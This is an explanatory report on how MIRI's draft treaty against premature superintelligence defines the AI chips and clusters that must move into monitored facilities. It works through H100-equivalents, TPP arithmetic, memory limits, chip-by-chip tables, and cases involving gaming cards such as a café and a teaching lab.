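# Defining which AI chips and clusters a treaty would move into monitored facilities

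## AI chips, training compute and the proposal to gather chips in monitored facilities

Some proposed international agreements would slow or halt the development of the most capable AI by controlling the hardware it needs. States that joined would keep their larger groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, which are declared sites where inspectors can check which chips are present and how operators use them. Such an agreement needs a rule for which hardware it covers. The rule must cover enough computing power that what remains outside can't defeat the agreement, without requiring inspectors to track gaming computers and university laboratories.

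One of the most detailed texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary on them. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would bar everyone from building it until the dangers are under control.

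### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Most of the computation in a modern model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU, which developed from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Google's TPU is another kind. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. It is no longer the newest chip, but the Institute for Progress reported that as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used chips of its generation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

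Each chip has its own fast memory, called accelerator memory, which limits how large a model it can hold. A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least three H100s. Training the same model takes several times more memory, because the chips must also store the values used to adjust the parameters.

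Operators mount the chips in servers, often eight H100s to a server, and join servers into a cluster to work on one job. The links between chips and between servers are called the interconnect, and their speed is the interconnect bandwidth. Chips in one server exchange data much faster than chips in separate servers, and distance usually slows the exchange further. A hundred chips in one room are therefore more useful for training a large model than the same number spread across a hundred offices.

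### Training, inference and two measures of computation

Training sets a model's parameters. The model processes examples, and the training program repeatedly measures how far the outputs miss the target and adjusts the parameters slightly. Running the finished model to answer questions or write code is called inference. Most AI chips can do both. The main outward difference is the traffic between chips. During training, chips must keep combining their adjustments, whereas during inference, separate copies of a model can answer separate users with little contact. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth than inference, according to Scher and colleagues.

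People use the word "compute" for two quantities. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic operations done, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does per second. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, a common 16-bit number format. At that rate, one chip would take 117 days to perform 10^22 operations and about 32 years to perform 10^24. A thousand chips would perform 10^24 in under twelve days. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak rate, a share known as utilisation. At 50 percent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, these times double.

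A treaty that caps the total FLOP of a training run therefore does not, by itself, cap the number of chips anyone owns. A small cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough, but a limit on hardware makes the time required impractical.

### The training limits

Article IV of the draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the code, data and estimated FLOP beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The agreement also limits additional training of models that already existed when it took effect to 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released many of those models openly, so no treaty could recall them, but it could forbid large modifications.

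These limits are low. MIRI estimated in a post explaining them that a run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. One reader replied that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. The draft agreement would thus ban some training runs that fall below both laws' thresholds.

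MIRI would rather limit what AI models can do than how much computation is used to train them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late if the model is dangerous. Developers can estimate in advance how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the training will take.

### Why the limits lead to hardware

Enforcing a ban on large training runs depends on being able to detect them. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is serving customers, and the owner can claim to be doing the second. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart examined this problem in a 2024 paper on verification. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes methods that include logging what the chips do, re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and classifying jobs from their power draw and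 network traffic. All of these methods require the inspector to know where the chips are.

Chips are much easier to find than training runs because they are expensive and specialised, training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and very few companies produce them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states might check each other's AI work. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100 chips) are easy to detect from their size and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI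 Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as independent evidence on such sites, to be combined with other methods.

Article VI of the draft agreement places chip production under monitoring, and Article V deals with the chips that already exist. Production is growing so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small fraction of the total. Scher and colleagues still reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's supply. A state with a large hidden stock could train a forbidden model however many chips everyone else had declared.

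Once inspectors have located the chips, they must still find out what the chips are being used for. On-chip mechanisms could in principle monitor this, but present security features would not stop a capable state from tampering with them. Scher and colleagues expect good on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, based on estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Until then, inspectors need physical access to the chips, and they can only cover a limited number of sites. Article V therefore requires each state to gather its covered chip clusters into monitored facilities. Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside, on the reasoning that a banned training run on so little hardware would take impractically long.

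Proponents acknowledge several of the argument's weak points. The 2024 paper warned that inspecting large data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so any fixed hardware limit becomes less effective over time. Article VIII restricts AI research partly for that reason. The approach also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the drafters judged that inference on those models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They conceded that if that changed before an agreement was reached, the agreement would have to police inference too, which is harder and more intrusive.

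### What consolidation would mean for owners

Under Article V, each state would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to locate its covered chip clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The list would give the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers where available, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. The facilities would have to be open to physical inspection and few enough to monitor. One possible standard in the text is that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

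The draft agreement does not require governments to take ownership of the chips. A company with a large data centre could keep its chips there and still own them, provided it admitted the monitors. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely. The drafters do not consider this especially burdensome, since cloud computing customers already use machines remotely.

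Owners would lose much of their freedom to decide what the chips do. They would need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and if inspectors had no adequate way to verify a site's activity, the operator would have to switch the AI hardware off. Owners could also lose title to the chips. The commentary mentions that the United States might consolidate chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. A state that broke the rules might have to relinquish AI hardware as a penalty, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

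Two bodies would run the system. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and approve challenge inspections, short-notice visits that one state requests because it suspects another. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of receiving declarations, approving transfers, coordinating inspections, choosing verification methods and keeping a list of permitted training techniques. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and either member of the Council could veto the body's decisions. The United States and China would also keep checking each other with their own intelligence services, because neither is likely to rely on an international office alone.

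### Where the proposal stands

No government has adopted the draft agreement. MIRI's technical governance team wrote it as an illustration, and the first version accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that many people, including members of Congress, had been asking for concrete proposals, and acknowledges that its writers "are not policy experts". Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the agreement under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, and the abstract still stated that the political will for it did not exist.

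The idea has other advocates. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's plan would place auditors in chip factories and data centres until each country could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in inspected "white sites".

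Politicians have come closer to discussing the subject but have not addressed the details. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the United Nations that September, but added that the situation required practical solutions. The same week, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported on an American bill, unlikely to pass Congress, that would also pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

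MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes many of its thresholds as a "best guess" and says they need further study. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws relate the FLOP used in training to how well a model predicts text, but they do not show how better prediction translates into dangerous abilities, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes the Strict Threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It imagined that date as one or two years away. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a two-year delay would let a 10^24 FLOP run achieve what had previously taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster than that.

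Even if negotiators settled the training limits, they would still have to write the rule that decides which hardware goes into monitored facilities. It needs seven parts:

- a unit, so that inspectors can add up chips of different makes (the draft agreement uses the H100-equivalent);
- an item definition, which determines which processors enter the sum, and whose exact wording the drafters left to an annex;
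- a cluster test for deciding when separate chips form one set, whether because they share a building, have fast links or work together;
- a size limit, above which a cluster must be declared;
- exemptions, if the parties want to spare particular users or purposes;
- counting rules for awkward cases, such as broken chips, which the draft agreement treats as working until someone certifies their destruction;
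- a revision procedure, because chips and algorithms will keep changing after the parties sign.

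## Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

Article II of the draft agreement defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion FP16 operations a second or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. The two definitions give the same result for an H100, but their results differ by a factor of two for some newer chips. A set of chips becomes a covered chip cluster when it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s.

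The draft specifies the SXM version of the H100, which sits directly on a server's main board. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card that does only about three quarters as many operations per second.

### How TPP works

TPP comes from American export controls, which use it to decide which chips need a licence. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

The technical notes in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define the terms. A multiply-accumulate step, the basic operation in AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of these steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure makers print on data sheets as TOPS or TFLOPS. Bit length is the number of bits in the inputs to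 the multiplication, or in the longer input if they differ.

An H100 can do 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. An H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length gives both rates the same score. Otherwise, a chip's score would double whenever someone quoted the shorter format. In the Federal Register's example, a chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

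A "non-sparse" rate excludes the speed that some chips gain by skipping multiplications by zero when many elements of a matrix are zero. Qualcomm (2025) describes a dense matrix as one in which most or all of the elements are non-zero. Chip makers often advertise the higher, sparse rate. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FP16 operations a second, with a footnote that the rate is half as high without sparsity. A state that used the listed rate in its declaration would count each H100 as two H100-equivalents.

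The American notes also specify that if a chip works at several bit lengths with different TPPs, the highest TPP counts. The draft agreement's formula doesn't state which bit length to use.

### The compute limit and the memory limit

Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 16 × 15,824, or 253,184, and a combined memory of 16 × 80 GB, or 1,280 GB. A set of chips that exceeds either figure is a covered cluster. The memory limit is meant to hinder training runs spread over several small clusters. An earlier wording, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, had only the compute limit and rounded the H100's performance to 990 trillion operations a second.

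The number 15,824 appears twice in the current text with different meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and the combined rate of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 × 16 chips). The two match only because the bit length and the number of chips are both 16. Anyone who took 15,824 as the TPP limit for a whole cluster would set the limit at a single H100.

A smaller flaw is that the draft defines the H100-equivalent as a unit of operations per second but also uses it to state the memory limit. The figure of 1,280 GB makes the intention clear, but a final text should state the memory limit in gigabytes alone.

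At two bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB of memory can hold a 640-billion-parameter model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the same memory would be enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. Owners can fit larger models by using shorter number formats or moving some data to slower memory.

Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A mixed cluster of eight H100s and three B200s totals 15.6 H100-equivalents and 1,216 GB of memory, so it may stay outside monitoring. One more H100 would take it over both limits.

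### How many of each chip reach the limits

The table below divides each limit by what one chip contributes. The smaller result shows which limit an owner would reach first. TPP is the highest value across the chip's number formats, as in the American rule, and all rates are dense unless noted.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips equal to compute limit | Chips equal to memory limit | Limit reached first | Most chips allowed outside |
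|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16.0 | 16.0 | both together | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 16.0 | 9.1 | memory | 9 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200 systems) | 40,000 | 192 | 6.3 | 6.7 | compute | 6 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300 systems) | 60,000 | 288 | 4.2 | 4.4 | compute | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 1.8 | 4.4 | compute | 1 |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 32 | 17.2 | 40.0 | compute | 17 |
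| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 192 | 6.9 | 6.7 | memory | 6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | about 21 | 10.0 | memory | 10 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | up to 2,000,000 (sparse) | 44 | 0.1 or more | 29.1 | compute | 0 or 1 |

Most of the figures are makers' specifications, and a few are calculated from comparisons between generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's inference rate as 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, five times the GB200's, so the GB200's rate is 10 quadrillion. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists the GB200's memory as 192 GB. It also gives a Rubin system's 4-bit inference speed as 3.3 times that of a GB300 system, which implies about 15 quadrillion operations a second for each GB300 chip. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Rubin system lists 20.7 TB of the fastest memory across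 72 chips, or 288 GB per chip.

The memory limit makes the rule stricter for the H200 than for the H100, although the two chips compute at the same rate. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at both limits and may stay outside monitored facilities. Two eight-chip H200 servers also have 16 H100-equivalents of compute, but they hold 2,256 GB, so their owner would have to declare them. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has more memory than an H100 but computes more slowly, so its owner would reach the memory limit with about half as many chips as the compute limit allows.

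For the B200, B300 and TPU v7, the two limits almost coincide, and small differences in specification determine which is reached first. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip sales, notes that Nvidia rates its B200 and B300 chips about 10 percent higher in GB200 and GB300 systems than on their own. Standalone B200s therefore reach the compute limit at about seven chips, compared with 6.3 for those in GB200 systems. An eight-chip B200 server is over the limit either way. An annex to the agreement would have to list the versions of each chip separately.

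The draft's examples of covered clusters fit this arithmetic. A pod of 32 TPU v6e chips has about 30 H100-equivalents of compute but only 1,024 GB of memory, so only its compute qualifies it as a covered cluster. A GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 B200s, has about 182 H100-equivalents.

### Chips with very fast 4-bit arithmetic

For years, halving the length of the numbers a chip processed roughly doubled its speed, so it made little difference which format a unit used. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin break that pattern. The B300's 4-bit rate is 50% higher than the B200's, but its 16-bit rate is the same. The gap is wider for Rubin: Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 4 quadrillion 16-bit (FP16) operations a second for each chip, while Nvidia quotes 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for training.

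The value of one chip in H100-equivalents then depends on the method:

| Chip | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 (GB200) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 (GB300) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Under the FP16 definition, an owner could keep three Rubin chips outside monitoring. Under the highest-TPP definition, the owner could keep one.

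The choice affects how long a banned training run would take. The draft agreement counts a run's FLOP as the higher of its equivalent FP16 operations and its total operations in the format used, so a 4-bit operation counts as one full operation. Scher and colleagues calculated that sixteen H100s, working in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation, would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. At the same utilisation and Nvidia's 4-bit training rate, one Rubin chip would need about 1.8 years, close to what the drafters intended. Three Rubin chips would need about seven months.

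The highest TPP is therefore the better match for the training limits, but it overcounts chips used for higher-precision work. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and much scientific and AI work needs more precision. For 16-bit work, a Rubin chip is equivalent to only four H100s, but the rule would count it as almost nine. The draft already allows this kind of overcounting by using the higher of two FLOP totals for training. Its definition of a covered chip cluster also refers to the sum of per-chip TPP, which suggests that the drafters meant TPP to be the deciding measure. They would still need to add the American instruction to use the highest value.

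Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), an earlier American unit, took operations on short numbers into account. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials concluded that CTP had not kept up with changes in computer design and did not adequately separate ordinary commercial machines from specialised high-performance ones.

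### Advertised and tested rates

It can also be hard to tell dense rates from sparse ones, as with Rubin. Nvidia quotes 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for training and 50 quadrillion for inference. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, assumes that the inference figure is the sparse one. If so, the chip's TPP is 140,000 rather than 200,000. With either figure, one Rubin chip is below the compute limit and two exceed it, so the choice doesn't affect the status of a cluster made only of Rubin chips, but it could affect that of a mixed cluster.

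The American rule uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. That works when companies want their products to look fast, but under a treaty, a state that designs its own chips would have a reason to publish low figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, offers a possible remedy in its rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before export, and it may test a sample it picks from each batch. An international version would need a laboratory that both sides trust.

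Testing would also raise the question of what "effective" computing capacity means in the draft. The formula adds up theoretical peaks, but the word could suggest the rate that a cluster achieves in practice. Peaks are easier to check, and an owner can't lower them by running the chips badly, so "effective" could be deleted from the definition.

### Chips with little memory, and memory outside the chip

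Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in separate memory chips mounted beside the processor. A few designs use memory built into the processor, which is much faster but takes up so much space that little fits. The Cerebras WSE-3, a dinner-plate-sized processor cut from a whole silicon wafer, has 44 GB of this built-in memory, so an owner would need 30 of these processors to exceed the memory limit.

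Whether a single Cerebras wafer must be monitored depends on the compute limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the result depends on sparsity. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 126 H100-equivalents, but that figure appears to include the benefit of skipping multiplications by zero. If the dense rate, which excludes that benefit, is less than about an eighth of the advertised one, the wafer falls below the limit and could stay outside monitoring.

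The memory limit would barely constrain smaller chips of this kind. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* describes an accelerator in the Rubin product family that has about 500 MB of on-chip memory and reads it at about 80 TB a second. A cluster would need more than 2,500 of them to exceed 1,280 GB, although each reads its memory about 24 times as fast as an H100. This is tolerable as long as their operations count towards the compute limit, because a cluster has to stay below both limits.

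A system whose chips have little on-chip memory can also have a lot of memory elsewhere. Cerebras sells separate units that store a model's parameters and stream them to the wafer during training. Nvidia's Rubin system has 20.7 TB of memory attached to its AI chips and another 54 TB of ordinary memory attached to its general-purpose processors. The draft doesn't define "accelerator memory". If the term covers only the memory attached to the AI chips, five Rubin chips exceed the limit. If it covers all 75 TB of what Nvidia calls fast-access memory, each chip's share is just over 1 TB and two chips exceed it. The narrow reading fits the draft's figure of 80 GB per H100, but it would let an owner replace some of the counted memory with memory elsewhere in the system, though the system would run slower.

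### Why the drafters count operations

Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider speed the most relevant measure across different chip designs. They acknowledge that fast memory and other features affect training but think these matter less. Operations per second also fits the training limits, because a limit on a cluster's speed directly sets the shortest time in which it could complete a banned run. A limit on price or power would need a conversion that changed with every new chip. They chose the H100 as the reference because people already used it as one.

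Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold by large designers, also uses H100-equivalents and calls operations per second the single most useful measure. Unlike the draft, it divides a chip's peak dense rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, because Epoch AI understands that leading AI companies now commonly use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents by this method. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these paper specifications. It also notes that TPP can give other ratios, but that this usually doesn't matter because speed rises as bit length falls.

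A common unit is better than counting chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Google's TPU shipments had grown about 65 percent in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power shipped had doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A treaty that counted chips would have missed part of the growth in computing power.

Other analysts use related units. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies Epoch AI's method to China's stock of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures large AI clusters by 16-bit rate. The American think tank CNAS (2026) uses H200-equivalents to count chips that China might buy. An H200-equivalent is the same as an H100-equivalent for compute, but a memory limit based on sixteen H200s would be 2,256 GB, so negotiators couldn't swap the reference chip without changing the rule. They also couldn't take numbers directly from these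 studies, because a Rubin chip counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by one method and 8.8 by another.

### Memory bandwidth, power, area and price

The best argument for another unit is based on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. When a language model writes text, the chip rereads the model's parameters for each new word or part of a word. This often takes longer than the calculations, so a chip that can do more operations per second isn't necessarily faster. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China under export controls, shows how much the two measures can differ. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200. Yet IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

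On that estimate, almost a hundred H20s would fit under the draft's compute limit, and they could do as much inference as about 115 H100s. The memory limit closes most of this gap. An H20 has 96 GB, so an owner could keep only thirteen outside monitoring, and they would do about as much inference as sixteen H100s. The match is partly luck, because memory capacity and bandwidth are different properties, but chips with high capacity usually have high bandwidth too.

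The 2026 American export rule limits memory bandwidth directly. Chips sold to China qualify for case-by-case review only if their TPP is below 21,000 and the bandwidth of their DRAM, the usual kind of separate memory, is below 6,500 GB a second. Applicants must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. A treaty could also limit memory bandwidth, but the limit would have to include on-chip memory, or it would miss the Cerebras wafer. The draft restricts training and allows inference on existing models, so it needs a bandwidth limit less than an agreement that also restricted inference would.

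Electrical power is more useful for finding undeclared sites than for defining which clusters count. Inspectors can measure it from outside a building. Sixteen H100s draw at most 11.2 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double the total for a data centre, according to Epoch AI. But power is a poor guide to computing capacity. The plug-in version of the H100 delivers about 50 percent more operations per watt than the SXM version at their maximum ratings, and owners can adjust the SXM version's power setting. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt, so a fixed power limit would allow more computing every year.

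American export rules already use chip area to calculate "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The second test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A treaty has less need for that test because it adds up the capacity of the whole cluster, so dividing the same capacity among smaller chips wouldn't lower the total. Area alone would treat old and new chips of the same size as equal.

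Price would be easy for owners to understand but would make an unstable legal limit, because a shortage could push a cluster over it without anyone adding a chip. Epoch AI estimates that H100-generation chips cost $27,000–35,000 each in 2022 and $22,000–30,000 in 2025. Reported prices for a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, depending on the buyer and the source.

*The Case for Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the FLOP has become too crude a unit now that numbers range from 2 to 64 bits. It proposes the more fundamental change of measuring how much information a computation yields, in bits per second. This would put low- and high-precision arithmetic on one scale, but the result would depend on the calculation as well as the chip, whereas an inspector can work out TPP from the hardware alone.

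## Which processors count: data-centre accelerators, consumer GPUs and general-purpose chips

The H100-equivalent lets inspectors add up different chips, but the agreement must also specify which processors to count. An H100 clearly counts. Gaming PCs, phones and ordinary servers can also run AI models, and many contain circuits built to do so. A treaty could define the covered chips by purpose, counting those that their makers designed or sold for data centres, or by capability, counting any chip that could do the work.

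### Purpose tests and capability tests

American export controls combine the two. The 2023 rule in the Federal Register exempts a chip from the AI chip controls if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5080 is exempt because Nvidia sells it for gaming and its TPP is about 3,600. Its performance density is about 9.5, well above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip with the same TPP needs a licence for export to China.

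The faster RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so it fails the second condition. Its exporter can still use a lighter procedure, notifying the government and waiting 25 days for any objection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* allows this procedure except for chips that both reach the upper performance limits and are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter".

A test based on a chip's purpose is easy to apply if the chip is labelled honestly, but the seller chooses the label. Slides from NVIDIA (2025) present its Blackwell gaming chips as sharing an architecture with its data-centre chips and being optimised for rendering images with the help of neural networks. NVIDIA's white paper on the gaming cards describes the largest chip as a product for gaming, content creation and AI. It also describes a lighting method that trains tiny neural networks on the card during play,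 so even ordinary gaming can involve training AI.

In 2023, American officials asked the public how to define non-data-centre chips more precisely. Their 2026 rule on sales to China sets limits by speed and memory bandwidth rather than by how a chip is marketed. Marketing labels would be less reliable for a treaty than for export controls, because a state-owned chip designer might not market its products at all.

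Article II of the draft agreement defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". Its examples are GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), the small AI processors in many phones and laptops. The term "may" also include hardware designed for other uses if owners can effectively repurpose it.

The commentary goes further with a capability test. The state must put chips under monitoring if they could be configured to train or run AI and together exceed the size limit. Scher and colleagues don't think a clear line exists between AI chips and others, so they rely on the size limit instead. A few borderline chips can't train much, but a large enough set could be dangerous even if all of them were labelled as gaming chips.

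That reasoning is sound for clusters, but the legal text doesn't yet express it. "Designed primarily" would exclude a gaming card, "may also include" leaves its status unclear, and only the commentary clearly covers it. The capability test also depends on the definition of AI, which the drafters concede may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. Almost any computer can run a spellchecker, so a test based on the ability to run AI would exclude very little under that definition. A final text could refer instead to the ability to train neural networks and set a minimum speed.

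### Rules that apply to a single chip

The size limit can replace a bright line only in rules that have a size limit. Several of the draft's rules apply to AI chips in any quantity:

- Article V requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, including transfers within a country.
- Article V also forbids anyone to destroy AI chips without oversight.
- Article VI tracks all new AI chips from production until someone installs them in a declared cluster.
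- Article VIII restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips.

If a gaming card counts as an AI chip, a student who sells a used one needs international approval, and a shop can't sell a new one for use at home. The drafters evidently didn't intend this. For chip production, their commentary on Article VI treats AI chips as easy to recognise by their specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor.

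The two signs conflict for gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, which has matrix-multiplication circuits but uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, instead of HBM. HBM is also a poor test for the most powerful chips, because the Cerebras wafer keeps its 44 GB of fast memory on the processor itself. The only firm boundary in Article II is the manufacturing process. AI chips are a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one, so none of the rules cover chips made with older processes.

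The draft could avoid these problems by using two terms. The first, a list of named data-centre chips that the Coalition Technical Body would update, could govern production, transfers and destruction. The second, the wider capability definition, would apply only when someone gathers enough hardware to approach the size limit.

### How many gaming cards reach the limits

The table applies the draft's two limits, a combined TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 GB of memory, to the specifications in NVIDIA's white paper. It uses dense rates and each card's highest TPP. A set of cards must be declared once it exceeds either limit.

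| Gaming card | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Cards needed to exceed compute limit | Cards needed to exceed memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2,278 | 0.14 | 24 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 0.12 | 12 | 129 | 107 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 | 38 | 41 |

An owner may therefore keep 47 RTX 4090s or 37 RTX 5090s outside monitoring. Both counts assume that the card keeps its running totals in 16-bit numbers when it multiplies 16-bit inputs. Training often needs 32-bit totals for accuracy, which halves the speed of both cards. It would then take 96 RTX 4090s or 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the compute limit, but the owner would reach the memory limit first, at 54 or 41 cards. The choice of rate therefore affects the number of cards allowed less than the halved speed suggests.

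Owners could easily calculate a card's TPP from the wrong number. NVIDIA's product page for the GeForce RTX 5090 advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is the 4-bit rate with sparsity, according to the white paper. Anyone who multiplied that figure by four bits would get double the card's real TPP and wrongly conclude that 19 cards exceed the limit. An official list of each card's TPP would spare owners the calculation.

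A cluster of 38 RTX 5090s has the same rated performance as 16 H100s. Under the drafters' assumptions about precision and utilisation, it would take two years to reach the Strict Threshold, or four years with 32-bit accumulation. It would also draw up to 22 kilowatts, about twice as much as the H100s. Gaming cards are an inefficient way to train a large model, but a treaty could not ignore sizeable groups of them.

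### A gaming café, a teaching lab and a rendering studio

Under the draft, chips can form a cluster simply by being in the same place, even if they do not work together. Some businesses and universities might own 38 of the fastest gaming cards and so be covered, though households are unlikely to own that many.

A gaming café with 40 PCs, each with an RTX 5090, has about 17 H100-equivalents, so the state would have to declare it. If the café used RTX 5070s instead, it could have up to 106 PCs without exceeding a limit. A café with 120 of these PCs would exceed the memory limit, although its computing capacity would be only 15 H100-equivalents.

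Moving the cards to a larger data centre, the draft's usual remedy for small clusters, would leave the café's PCs without graphics cards. Selling three of the 40 cards would bring the café below both limits, but Article V forbids states to split up or reassign chips so that a cluster is no longer covered. The clause is meant to stop deliberate evasion, but it doesn't distinguish a state hiding a training cluster from a café owner who would accept slower PCs to avoid inspections.

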